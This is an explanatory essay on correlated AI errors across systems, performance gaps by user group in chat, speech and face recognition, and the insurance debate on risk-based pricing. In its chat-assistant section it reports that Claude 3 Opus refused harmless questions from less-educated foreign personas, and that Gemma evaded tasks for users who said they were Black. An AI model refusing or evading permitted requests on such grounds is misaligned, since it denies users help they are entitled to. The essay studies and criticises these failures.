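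Large language models also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Still, a user who checks one model's answer against another's can easily mistake a shared error for confirmation.

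Two models' errors coincided more often if the models came from the same company or had the same architecture. Errors also coincided more often between more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. As models improve, a second model may therefore correct a smaller share of the first one's remaining errors.

Choosing models that differ from one another helps a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models from 20 providers on ten benchmarks. They estimated how differently two models produce text by how poorly their answers to unrelated prompts compress together. In the most varied sets of five models, all five were wrong on 0.39 fewer questions per 100 than in other equally capable sets. Majority voting improved somewhat more, with 11.4 wrong answers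 per 100 instead of 12.7.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, using 20 language models to score real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. If all 20 used the same model, 75% would get none, because every firm would pick the same quarter. When each firm used a model chosen at random from the 20, about 20% got none. The firms all advertised the same job, and some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuitable for it.

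*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from actual hiring. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants by how they play online games, covering 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company used 555 models for 1,746 positions, but 12 of the games were the same for every position, and applicants could play them only once every 330 days. A poor session could therefore count against someone at several employers. Of those who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If the decisions were independent, about 3% would be rejected for all four at the average rejection rate of 41.8%. This comparison is rough because some positions are stricter than others, but the excess remained when the researchers used each position's own rejection rate. Even among people who applied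 for ten positions, 4% were rejected for all of them.

Applying more widely would have helped. The researchers had pymetrics score 939 of the applicants with 495 of its models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But an applicant would have to try 25 positions like those that similar people apply for to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%. If decisions were independent, 10 would be enough. Nobody knows how many of the rejections were errors, since a person unsuited to every job they applied for may rightly get none of them.

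Jobs also differ from most AI services because they are limited in number. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. When Kim and colleagues gave each simulated firm a single vacancy, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better if all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from. The limit on jobs is a good reason not to read the 20% in the first simulation as an unemployment rate. It doesn't apply to speech recognition or medical diagnosis, where a correct answer for one person takes nothing away from anyone else.

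### Shared weaknesses or hard cases

Systems can also fail together because some cases are hard. The middle row of the earlier table has 80 joint failures. A tester who knows only the average error rates would expect four, but one who knows that 5,000 users have a 4% risk with either service would expect 80. The second tester finds no excess, although the services still fail the same people.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, showed how much this matters for language models. They borrowed a method from educational testing, in which the chance that model *j* answers question *i* correctly is:

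$$P(\text{correct})=\Phi(a_i\theta_j+d_i)$$

Here *θ<sub>j</sub>* is the model's ability, *d<sub>i</sub>* is how easy the question is, and *a<sub>i</sub>* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. Any agreement between models beyond what this formula predicts counts as excess. Their first experiment used the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues. They first treated all questions as equally easy, and most pairs of models showed strong excess agreement. When they let the questions differ, much of the excess vanished, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

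Their second experiment undermines this apparent evidence that difficulty is the explanation. They trained 57 models to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the rest were neural networks and logistic regressions. When applied to the forests alone, the method found almost no excess agreement, even though models of the same type should have similar weaknesses. It detected the agreement among the forests only as the researchers added the other types, and then 25 artificial models that were right or wrong at random. The same happened when they started with only OpenAI's language models and added those of other companies.

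The method infers which questions are hard from which ones the models get wrong. If every model in the set has the same weakness, the formula attributes the shared failures to hard questions, so monoculture is hardest to detect when it is most complete. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement, so data alone can't determine which baseline is right.

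The researchers could not tell which explanation was correct for the leaderboard of mostly proprietary models. The evidence for monoculture was stronger on the other leaderboard, which consists mainly of openly available models. Those models fell into two clusters that matched developer and model family better than accuracy or strengths in particular subjects. The researchers advise testers to include a varied set of models, justify their choice of baseline, and check whether the result holds under other reasonable baselines.

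Human performance can partly show whether systems fail together because the cases are hard, since people don't share the models' training. In the dermatology study, the two models failed together no more often than chance on images that both doctors had judged correctly, so difficulty probably explains much of their joint failure there. But the commercial systems all misread some faces on which most or all human annotators agreed. Toups and colleagues chose not to correct for difficulty, because a case that is hard for one kind of observer may be easy for another. For example, a human listener may easily understand a dialect that every speech recogniser fails on.

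If every system fails a user because the user's cases are difficult, the user can't blame developers for copying one another's weaknesses or say that a more varied market would have helped. But each error still costs 500 dollars, and a deployer can't answer by telling the user to try another system. The user can reasonably ask for a warning that the service is unreliable in such cases and, if a person would do better, for a way to reach one. Where the case is hard for people too, as with some skin lesions, the deployer should at least not present the answer as certain.

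### What more data and retraining can repair

Shared failures that come from training have different remedies depending on whether the cause lies in the data or in chance events during training. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyse both. Suppose a group makes up a share *p* of the population, and several developers train on the same *n* randomly drawn examples. The probability that the data contain nobody from the group is:

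$$P(\text{group missing})=(1-p)^n$$

If 50 in every 100,000 people speak a dialect (*p* = 0.0005), a random sample of 2,000 people has a 37% chance of including no speakers of it. Such a sample holds no evidence about how these speakers differ from anyone else, so every model trained on it may fail the same people, even if different developers build the models. With 10,000 people, the chance falls to 0.7%. Reducing it to 0.1% takes about 13,800 people, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 4,600 more. Cohen and colleagues prove that for some learning problems no method can avoid this need for extra data.

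If five developers each collected their own 2,000 examples, the chance that all five would miss the dialect would be 0.7%. Pooling those samples and training every developer's system on all 10,000 examples would leave that chance unchanged, but would cut each developer's own risk of missing the dialect from 37% to 0.7%. Sharing data is therefore harmful mainly when developers reuse an old sample instead of collecting new ones.

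This explanation works best for rare groups. The 5,000 people in pattern B are 5% of all users, so a random sample of just 100 users has more than a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If every service fails a group that large, the more likely causes are too few examples to learn from or a collection method that hardly reaches the group. For instance, if data come only from people who own the latest phone, collecting more data from the same source won't add owners of the old model.

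Retraining can help when the error depends on chance. Training usually involves random choices, such as the model's starting values, and two runs on the same data can fail different people. If each run has a 20% chance of failing a particular person and the runs fail independently, five runs will all fail that person only 0.03% of the time. The guarantee that Cohen and colleagues prove is more cautious. It covers methods whose prediction for a person, with the random choices held fixed, is the same on two different samples with a probability of at least 1 − *ρ*. If *q*, the chance that a single run fails the person, is below one half, then for most training samples:

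$$P(\text{all } k \text{ runs fail})\le(2q+\sqrt{\rho})^k$$

With *q* at 20%, *ρ* at 1% and five runs, the bound is about 3%, and it holds for at least 90% of training samples. More runs will not help if the group is missing from the data.

Developers can also split the data and train a separate model on each part. In an idealised setting with no mislabelled examples, two models trained on separate halves can have a lower guaranteed maximum rate of joint failure than one model trained on all the data and used twice. But each model learns from less data, so it may be less accurate on its own.

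A shared foundation model is harder to work around. Suppose training such a model has a 10% chance of leaving it with a blind spot for a certain group, and every service built on it then fails that group. The chance that five services all fail the group is 10% if they share one foundation model, but one in 100,000 if each uses its own independently trained model. Repeating only the final stage of training generally can't remove such a blind spot. A user looking for a fallback therefore needs to know both how accurate a rival service is and which foundation model it uses.

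## Finding out who the errors fall on and whether it could be known beforehand

After finding that errors cluster, in one system or across several, a tester still has to learn who is affected. Researchers have compared error rates by group for many systems, and the gaps are widest and best documented in speech and face recognition. The evidence on chat assistants is more mixed, partly because many tests use invented users.

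### Chat assistants

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested whether language models answer the same question less well for some people. The researchers gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, all multiple-choice. They put a short biography of the user before each question, except in a control condition, and varied the person's English, education and country. One biography described a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston, and another described a man from a small Russian village with little schooling and imperfect English.

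One experiment used four biographies, in pairs that differed only in education. The models answered these shares of the science questions correctly:

| Stated user | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| American, little education | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
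| Iranian, little education | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude failed to give the right answer to 31% of the questions from the less educated Iranian, compared with 4% when there was no biography. Being Iranian made almost no difference for a highly educated user, and having little education lowered the score for an American by only four points, so most of the increase came from the combination. GPT-4's results hardly changed, although in another experiment it scored two to three points lower for less educated users. Llama did nearly as badly for the highly educated American as for the less educated Iranian, so adding any biography at all may have made its answers worse.

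Claude also refused 10.9% of the questions from foreign users with little education, compared with 3.6% of the questions asked without a biography. In one case it declined to tell a villager when ovulation usually occurs because the question had nothing to do with fishing, cars or folk music. The other two models refused these users' questions no more often than questions asked without a biography.

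Few people include their biography when they ask a question, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies caricature people. Each type of user is also represented by only one or two biographies, so a result for "less educated foreigners" may depend on details of Alexei's. The set-up is closer to real use when an assistant stores facts about its users between conversations, as ChatGPT's memory feature does. The experiment is good evidence that a model can respond worse because of how the user is described, but it can't be used to estimate the error rate for real people with little schooling.

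Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested the effects of what users state about themselves separately from the effects of how they write. They asked two openly available models to complete about 2,200 sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions the user stated a race or nationality, while in others the instruction was in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Gemma-3-12B evaded the task 630 times when the user claimed to be Black, usually by asking for the full prompt or something similar, and 116 times when the instruction was in African American English. It evaded 95 times when the instruction was in standard English and the user stated no race or nationality, so most of the difference seems to come from the stated race. Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect bypasses the model's safety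 behaviour, but only Singlish, with 16 evasions, was clearly below the standard English level.

How fluently a person writes can affect the quality of the answer they get. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese requests for help with writing into English at different levels of fluency, and gave 5,000 of these translations to 34 openly available models. A one-point improvement in one aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. Someone at the bottom of the scale for one aspect would therefore get answers scoring 0.12 to 0.42 points lower than someone at the top. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. Another language model scored the answers, and it agreed only moderately with human raters.

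The best evidence from real users comes from *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), in which participants asked a shop's customer-service agent, built on GPT-4o, to return goods or change orders. Among about 220 Americans, the agent completed 50.6% of the tasks for white speakers of standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American English. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 older speakers of African American English took part. Younger participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. Race and dialect went together in the American sample, so it is impossible to tell which mattered.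 GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and an agent built on a current one would probably complete many more tasks for everybody.

Newer models show smaller gaps between languages in some tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) reports October 2025 results for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on engineering questions in Persian and English. Overall accuracy did not detectably differ between the languages, but models answered up to a fifth of the questions correctly in only one of the two. The formulas were identical in both versions, which probably helped keep overall accuracy similar. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), however, finds that on questions unrelated to local culture, every model tested did better in English than in any of 13 other languages, including French and Chinese.

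People with less education may also gain the most from an assistant. In the randomised experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), access to AI improved their work by almost 0.4 standard deviations more than it improved the work of highly educated participants. An assistant that fails these users more often can still be much better for them than no assistant, so a warning that drives them away could leave them worse off.

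### Speech recognition

Speech researchers usually report the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) gives the following rates for recordings from the US Pacific Northwest. The Yakama are a Native American people of the region.

| System | White | African American | Chicanx | Yakama |
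|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

White speakers had the lowest error rate on every system, tied with African Americans on IBM's. But Amazon's error rate for its worst-served group was lower than any of the other three systems' rates for white speakers. A deployer using one of those three could therefore help every group more by switching to Amazon than by closing the gap within its current system, although Amazon's error rate for Chicanx speakers would still be nearly twice its rate for white speakers.

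*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that such gaps did not consistently shrink in newer systems. It tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, and in each set compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points. It narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it widened again with the most recent systems. Choosing the accent with the highest error rate exaggerates the typical gap, but it doesn't explain why the gap persists.

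Some later systems were much worse than earlier ones. For speakers of English whose first language is Nkore, from Uganda, the word error rate on one set was 65 points higher with a 2023 system from Meta than with the previous system in the series. The previous system came from OpenAI, so no single product got worse by that much, but a deployer who switched from it to Meta's would have exposed its users to the increase in errors. Developers may easily miss this kind of decline. Metzger and colleagues found that only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' technical reports took any account of different accents.

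The largest differences are among people with speech disorders. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on 732 recordings from eight people with dysarthria, a loss of control over the muscles used in speech. The leading services got 1% to 2% of the words wrong for the two speakers with mild dysarthria, but every service got more than 51% wrong for the four with severe dysarthria. Eight speakers are too few for precise rates, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. About 170 people in 100,000 have dysarthria, so even if a service got half of all their words wrong, this would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to its average error rate.

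Sometimes the software also writes down things that nobody said. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes a 2024 test of OpenAI's Whisper on more than 13,000 speech clips from a research collection on aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Whisper invented text more often for people who paused for a long time, which is a symptom of aphasia. Other developers have trained their models on Whisper's transcripts, so the fault may have spread to products that appear to be alternatives.

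### Face recognition

In face recognition, the person harmed is often not the user. British police compare a photograph of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, and a false match can direct an investigation at an innocent person. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the software, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5, for the Home Office. According to the AI Incident Database, the test found that at a lower setting the software had false match rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. These are shares of searches for people who are not in the database, so multiplying them by the total number of searches would overstate the number of false matches.

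Much depends on the threshold, the similarity score above which the software reports a possible match. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, describes internal documents about how police chiefs set it. In September 2024, the chiefs learned that the software produced more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. They raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the differences but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later. By November 2025, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from these searches. Nobody knows how many people the police questioned because of a false match.

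Live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, has a much better record on average. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's system in 2024–25 were correct, with the threshold set at 0.6. Ten errors are too few to show whether false alerts fall disproportionately on one group.

### Automated decisions on health, jobs and benefits

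A tester can check a transcript by listening to the recording, but finding wrongful rejections requires knowing who deserved to be accepted. That was the obstacle in the study of pymetrics' hiring records. Published error rates by group are also scarce for welfare benefits, where an agency may learn that a refusal was wrong only if the claimant appeals.

Sometimes the error is visible in a system's design. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) explains that the health-care algorithm favoured white patients over equally ill Black patients because its designers had it predict past health-care costs instead of medical need. Hilbert also describes a 2020 hiring system that, according to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, automatically rejected women over 54 and men over 59. The rule's error rate was 100% for qualified applicants above those ages, and it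 would not have wrongly rejected anyone younger.

### Users in mental distress

A failure can also be very rare and very serious. Hilbert cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million users and 20 billion messages a week, this comes to 630,000 people and 2 million messages, or about three such messages for each of these people. The average user sends about 22 messages of any kind a week.

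The estimate measures how many users show these signs in their messages. It does not measure how many people ChatGPT made ill, since many would have had the same symptoms without it, or how many answers were bad, since the assistant may have responded well and encouraged the person to get help. The estimate is also uncertain. If the detection method wrongly flagged one in 2,000 healthy users, 450,000 of the 630,000 cases would be mistakes. It would also miss anyone whose messages gave no sign of their condition.

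Counting failures would require reviewing the replies and deciding which could have made matters worse. If ChatGPT gave a dangerous reply to 1% of the 630,000, that would be 6,300 people a week, or 0.0007% of all users, which is too small a share to show up in an average. Showing that a reply caused harm would also require evidence about what happened to the person afterwards. Dozens of lawsuits now link psychotic breakdowns and suicides to AI assistants. They may provide such evidence in individual cases, but people who sue are not a random sample.

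### Four causes and how to tell them apart

These gaps can arise because the training data contain too little from a group, because the group's inputs are hard for any system, because of how people use the product, or because of choices by the developer or deployer. The causes overlap, as when a developer's design choice makes a group's data scarcer. Haq and Saldías cite research showing that African American English makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, and that the filters developers use to clean the data remove a disproportionate amount of it.

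Changing one thing at a time can help separate the causes. In the biography experiments the questions stayed the same, so the less educated Iranian's worse results must come from how the model responds to the biography, not from harder questions or clumsier wording. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect both biased training data and the use of human ratings in training, but didn't test either explanation.

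Running the same recordings through several systems is a good test of whether the inputs are too hard. Amazon's 9% for African American speakers shows that Apple's 24% and Google's 26% were avoidable. When every system fails, as with severe dysarthria, the speech may be hard for any machine, or every developer may have lacked suitable data. Adapting a system to the individual speaker can help decide between these explanations. Earlier research that Alsayegh and Masood cite reduced word errors by about 37% this way, so part of the problem was a lack of data about how that person speaks.

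Changing a setting while keeping the system and inputs fixed shows the effect of the deployer's choices. The police threshold is one such setting, and the instruction given to a model is another. GPT-4o sometimes switched to a different language when transcribing severely dysarthric speech, and an instruction to transcribe word for word cut its error rate from 60.1% to 52.9%. The remaining errors need another explanation. The choice of software version can also matter. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the police were using version 5.5 when 5.9 was current. The manufacturer says its upgrades greatly reduced the bias. The Home Office could have checked this claim by running both versions on the same photographs.

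The user's part in a failure is the hardest to isolate. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 of the failed customer-service conversations and attributed 62% of the failures to the user, 24.5% to the agent and 11% to both. They didn't break these figures down by dialect, so the figures can't explain why speakers of African American English had less success. The dialect gap was largest for errors in which the agent took the right action with the wrong details, which happened in 39% of tasks for speakers of African American English and 25% for speakers of standard American English. Users may have given the wrong details, or the agent may have misread them. To find out, someone could rewrite the same messages in standard American English, keeping every detail unchanged, and run the agent again.

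The easiest way to confirm that scarce data causes the errors would be to retrain a system with more examples from the affected group, but none of these group comparisons did that. Accent gaps persisted as speech systems grew, which suggests that more data of the usual kind isn't enough, though the systems came from different companies and differed in many other ways.

### Could anyone have known?

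To decide whether a real case belongs under pattern B or C, we need to know whether the trait was on record or easy to observe, and whether anyone knew, or could easily have found out, that people with it suffered more errors. The answers also need a date, because a case can move from C to B over time.

"Cheaply" should mean at a small cost compared with the losses. In the running example, a tester who suspects the right trait can confirm it by checking 500 requests from people who have it. At $5 a check, the test costs $2,500, while the errors cost users $1 million a year. Searching without a suspected trait is much more expensive, so a published finding about a similar system can greatly reduce the cost by suggesting one. The test has to count what a deployer could have found out, because otherwise a deployer could stay in pattern C by never testing.

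| Case | Trait | When the higher error rate was known or cheap to discover | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring system with age limits | Age, which the system itself used | From the first day | B |
| Health-care algorithm | Race, which hospitals could compare with illness | Probably from its introduction, by 2013; published in 2019 | B, though people treated it as C |
| Police face search | Sex, age and skin colour, visible in photographs | Discoverable from about 2019; partly known from 2022 | B |
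| Speech recognition and accents | Accent, labelled in public collections of recordings | Before 2021 | B for the group |
| Severe dysarthria | Diagnosis, usually known to the speaker | Before the 2025 test | B for the group |
| Assistants and less fluent English | Writing style, visible in every request | Between 2024 and 2026 | Moving from C to B |
| Exam questions whose answers change with the language | None known | Not yet | C |

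The police case has the clearest dates. US government testers were already studying demographic differences in face recognition at the end of 2019. Home Office tests in 2022 found more false matches for women and differences between racial groups, and police chiefs had a fuller account by September 2024. The Home Office published its *Summary* (2025) on 4 December. The next day, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. For the Home Office, the case was in pattern B at least three years before the people in the database could have known about it.

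A company can know which group is at risk without knowing who belongs to it. For example, a speech service can learn from public recordings that Vietnamese speakers of English face more errors without knowing which of its customers are Vietnamese. That is enough to improve the product or publish a warning, but not to charge or compensate particular people. Speakers with dysarthria often know about their condition, while the company may know nothing. For users in mental distress, the sign of higher risk may appear only during the conversation. OpenAI's estimate shows that the company can look for such signs, so users who show them belong in pattern B once they are detected. Those whose messages reveal nothing remain in pattern C.

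Developers often test agents by having a second language model play the customer, which can also hide a group the agent fails more often. Seshadri and colleagues compared an agent's success with simulated and real customers at each level of task difficulty. The average difference was 12 percentage points for speakers of standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American English. A deployer who relied on simulated customers would have the least accurate picture of the people its agent failed most often, even though a test with about 100 of them was enough to reveal the gap.

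## Choosing between equal sharing and charging by risk: the insurance debate

A company that knows which users its errors harm can charge them more for coverage, charge everyone the same, or refuse to cover them. Insurers have argued about this choice for decades. In *Efficiency and Fairness in Insurance Risk Classification*, Abraham (1985) traced the dispute to two ideas of what insurance is for. If its purpose is to assess risk, customers with different predicted losses should pay different prices, but if its purpose is for a group to share its members' losses, that difference matters much less. Abraham expected the conflict to be especially intense when losses vary by race, sex or age.

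### The case for charging by risk

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave actuarial fairness its modern form in 1963, though Fröhlich and Williamson trace the idea back to Aristotle's rule that equals deserve equal treatment and unequals unequal treatment. In insurance, "equal" means equal in risk. If *Y<sub>i</sub>* is the amount that person *i* will claim in a year and *D<sub>i</sub>* is that person's premium before expenses, the principle requires:

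$$D_i=\mathbb{E}(Y_i)$$

An insurer that charges by risk receives 200 dollars for taking on an expected loss of 200 dollars, so neither side gains at the other's expense. *Premium Justice* (Pantin, 2025) cites the legal scholar Spencer Kimball, who wanted insurers to measure the burden each policyholder shifts to the fund and charge exactly that. Pantin objects that commerce doesn't generally follow this rule. Many sellers charge a flat rate although some customers cost more to serve, and few people call this unjust, so defenders of charging by risk have to explain why insurance is different. Some draw on Robert Nozick's libertarian theory, in which people have a right to benefit from their own good health and to deal only with people they choose. That argument will persuade only readers who accept the inequalities such a right produces everywhere else.

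Economists rely more on adverse selection. *Economic Effects of Risk Classification Bans* (Dionne and Rothschild, 2014) notes that classification may make insurance markets more efficient by narrowing the gap between what customers and insurers know, though it may also be bad for equity. But people who dislike risk will pay somewhat more than their expected loss, so they stay in a pool that overcharges them slightly. Pantin argues that rough classes are therefore usually enough, and that habit, automatic renewal and people's poor knowledge of their own risk also hold pools together; examples of pools collapsing are surprisingly hard to find in practice.

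This cushion works only if the low-risk members also have some expected loss. Suppose everyone will pay up to 25% more than their expected loss, and the 5,000 users with the trait in pattern B face a loss of 200 dollars each. A pool that charges everyone the same price keeps all 100,000 users only if the other 95,000 have an expected loss of at least 33 dollars each. In pattern B they have none, so once they know this, they will stay only if they are required to.

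A single price may be worth charging even if some people give up their insurance. Imagine 800 low-risk people with an expected loss of 100 dollars each and 200 high-risk people with an expected loss of 400 dollars each. At risk-based prices, half of each group buys insurance, which covers 80,000 dollars of expected loss. At a single price of 200 dollars, suppose 283 low-risk people and 141 high-risk people buy. The number of buyers falls from 500 to 424, but the insurance now covers about 84,700 dollars of expected loss because more high-risk people have it. If low-risk customers were more sensitive to price, the covered loss could fall instead.

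Charging by risk can also encourage people to take care. When premiums reflect exposure to wildfire, fewer people want to live beside the forest, and those who do have a reason to protect their homes. Some car insurers use a small device in the car to continuously adjust the price to how the customer drives. But this argument supports charging only for things that customers can change. Most people agree that customers control whether they skydive or replace dead smoke-alarm batteries. As Pantin points out, the main disputes are over traits where people disagree about how much control the customer has.

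### The case for equal sharing

Many people at high risk did nothing to cause that risk. Luck egalitarians, including the philosophers Ronald Dworkin, Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen, accept inequalities that result from people's choices but object to those that result from their circumstances. On this view, an insurer that charges people more because they have a genetic disease makes an undeserved disadvantage worse.

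Fröhlich and Williamson argue that the line between choice and circumstance is a moral judgement. Life insurers began charging smokers more on a wide scale only in the 1980s, although people had known since the 1960s that smoking substantially shortened lives. The delay had to do with how acceptable smoking was. Quitting may also be much harder for someone with a genetic tendency to addiction, and moving away from an earthquake zone can take a large part of a family's savings. Calling a risk controllable implies that we can fairly expect the person to take the steps that would reduce it, and actuaries cannot determine from the data whether that expectation is fair.

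Another argument for equal sharing is based on need. US law bars health insurers from charging people more because of existing illnesses or genetic information. People can defend these rules without any theory of luck, since charging by risk can make medical care unaffordable for those who need it most. The argument is weaker for insurance that people can easily do without.

It is also unclear whether anyone has an expected loss of their own. Fröhlich and Williamson quote Abraham: "No one has a true expected loss." An insurer can observe whether a customer had a loss, but it can only estimate the probability by placing the customer in a group and using the group's average. Everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose half of the 5,000 users in pattern B write long requests, with a 6% error rate, and the other half write short ones, with a 2% error rate. An insurer that records only the original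 trait will charge each of them $200. An insurer that also records length will charge $300 for users who write long requests and $100 for those who write short ones. Both insurers' prices match accurate averages.

Finer sorting doesn't lead to a true individual price either. A model's prediction about one person is still based on data from other people who resemble that person. And if an insurer could foresee every error, there would no longer be any insurance, because about 1,680 users would pay for their own losses in full and everyone else would pay nothing.

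This objection refutes the idea that 200 dollars is simply the price that belongs to people with the trait, because the figure depends on which traits somebody decided to record. It doesn't defeat charging by risk, though. The 4% error rate is still a real fact about how the service treats these people, and they have good reason to want to know it.

Even among those who favour charging by risk, people can disagree about whether a given set of prices is fair. A test known as sufficiency avoids the need to know any individual's risk. Among people who pay the same premium *d*, average losses must be the same in each socially important group *A*:

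$$\mathbb{E}(Y\mid D=d,\,A=0)=\mathbb{E}(Y\mid D=d,\,A=1)$$

Suppose equal numbers of women and men have the trait in pattern B, and each pays a yearly premium of 200 dollars. If the women lose 150 dollars a year on average and the men lose 250, the premiums match the total losses, but the women get less cover for their money. An insurer could correct this by charging women and men different premiums, unless it were banned from using sex to set them.

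Sufficiency suits private insurance in which people share only the cost of bad luck. A flat charge of 10 dollars in pattern B automatically fails this test, because users with the trait lose 200 dollars on average and the rest lose nothing. The test therefore can't be used to decide whether people should share more than the cost of bad luck. Fröhlich and Williamson connect actuarial fairness with calibration, which requires predictions to match actual rates. They connect solidarity with independence, which requires prices to have the same distribution in every group. When average risks differ between groups, no set of prices can both be calibrated within each group and satisfy independence.

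### How courts limited pricing by sex

In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a pension plan that required about 2,000 female employees to contribute 14.84% more than comparable men. The plan paid men and women equal monthly pensions, but women live longer on average and so collect more payments. Nobody disputed the statistics, but the Court found the practice unlawful because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans employment discrimination, protects individuals. Many of the women would die earlier than the average man, and they would have taken home less pay with no benefit in return.

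The employer argued that men would otherwise subsidise women. The Court answered that when insurers group risks, the better risks always subsidise the poorer ones. Healthy workers pay for the medical care of less healthy ones, and unmarried workers pay towards the pensions of married ones. The Court held that only habit made one subsidy seem less fair than another.

The point about women who die early would, on its own, rule out almost any classification. Most of the high-risk users in pattern B also get through a year without an error, so a higher charge would give them nothing in return either. The Court decided the case as it did because Congress had forbidden employers to classify people by sex. It left most of the insurance industry alone and noted that an employer could still set aside equal sums for everyone and let retirees buy pensions on the open market.

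Arizona later argued that its own plan did much the same. State employees could save through companies the state had selected, all of which paid women lower monthly pensions for the same contributions. In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was discrimination too. Arizona had invited the companies to bid, signed contracts with them and given employees no other choice within the plan, so it was responsible for their terms. It would have been liable even if every insurer on the market had used separate tables for men and women. An employer who couldn't find an acceptable insurer had to provide the benefit itself or not offer it.

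The European Union extended the principle to private insurance outside employment. A 2004 directive required equal premiums and benefits for men and women, but let member states keep exceptions supported by statistics. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU* case summary, two individuals and a consumer organisation challenged the Belgian law that relied on this option. On 1 March 2011, in *Test-Achats*, the Court of Justice struck down the exception with effect from 21 December 2012. The court reasoned that the exception had no time limit and so worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment.

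According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), the ruling affected only new contracts and left pricing by age or disability untouched. Insurers could still use traits that correlate with sex, provided they were risk factors in their own right. In motor insurance, they could price by the size of the engine but not by the size or weight of the driver. They could also keep recording sex to estimate their total liabilities. An AI deployer could likewise record a trait to find out whom its errors affect, without charging anyone more because of it.

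### An egalitarian argument for risk-based prices

American states have mostly left insurers free to classify customers. Pantin cites a 2014 survey by three legal scholars, who found few state laws that ban pricing by suspect traits. Pantin suggests that such laws may be rare because many people sense that charging by risk is itself a form of equality. Pantin explains this equality by comparing what customers gain from insurance rather than what they pay for it.

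Charles has a genetic disease and expects medical costs of 5,000 dollars this year. David is healthier and expects 3,500. Both dislike uncertainty enough to pay 25% more than their expected costs. An insurer with no expenses of its own could charge each of them 4,250 dollars or his own expected costs.

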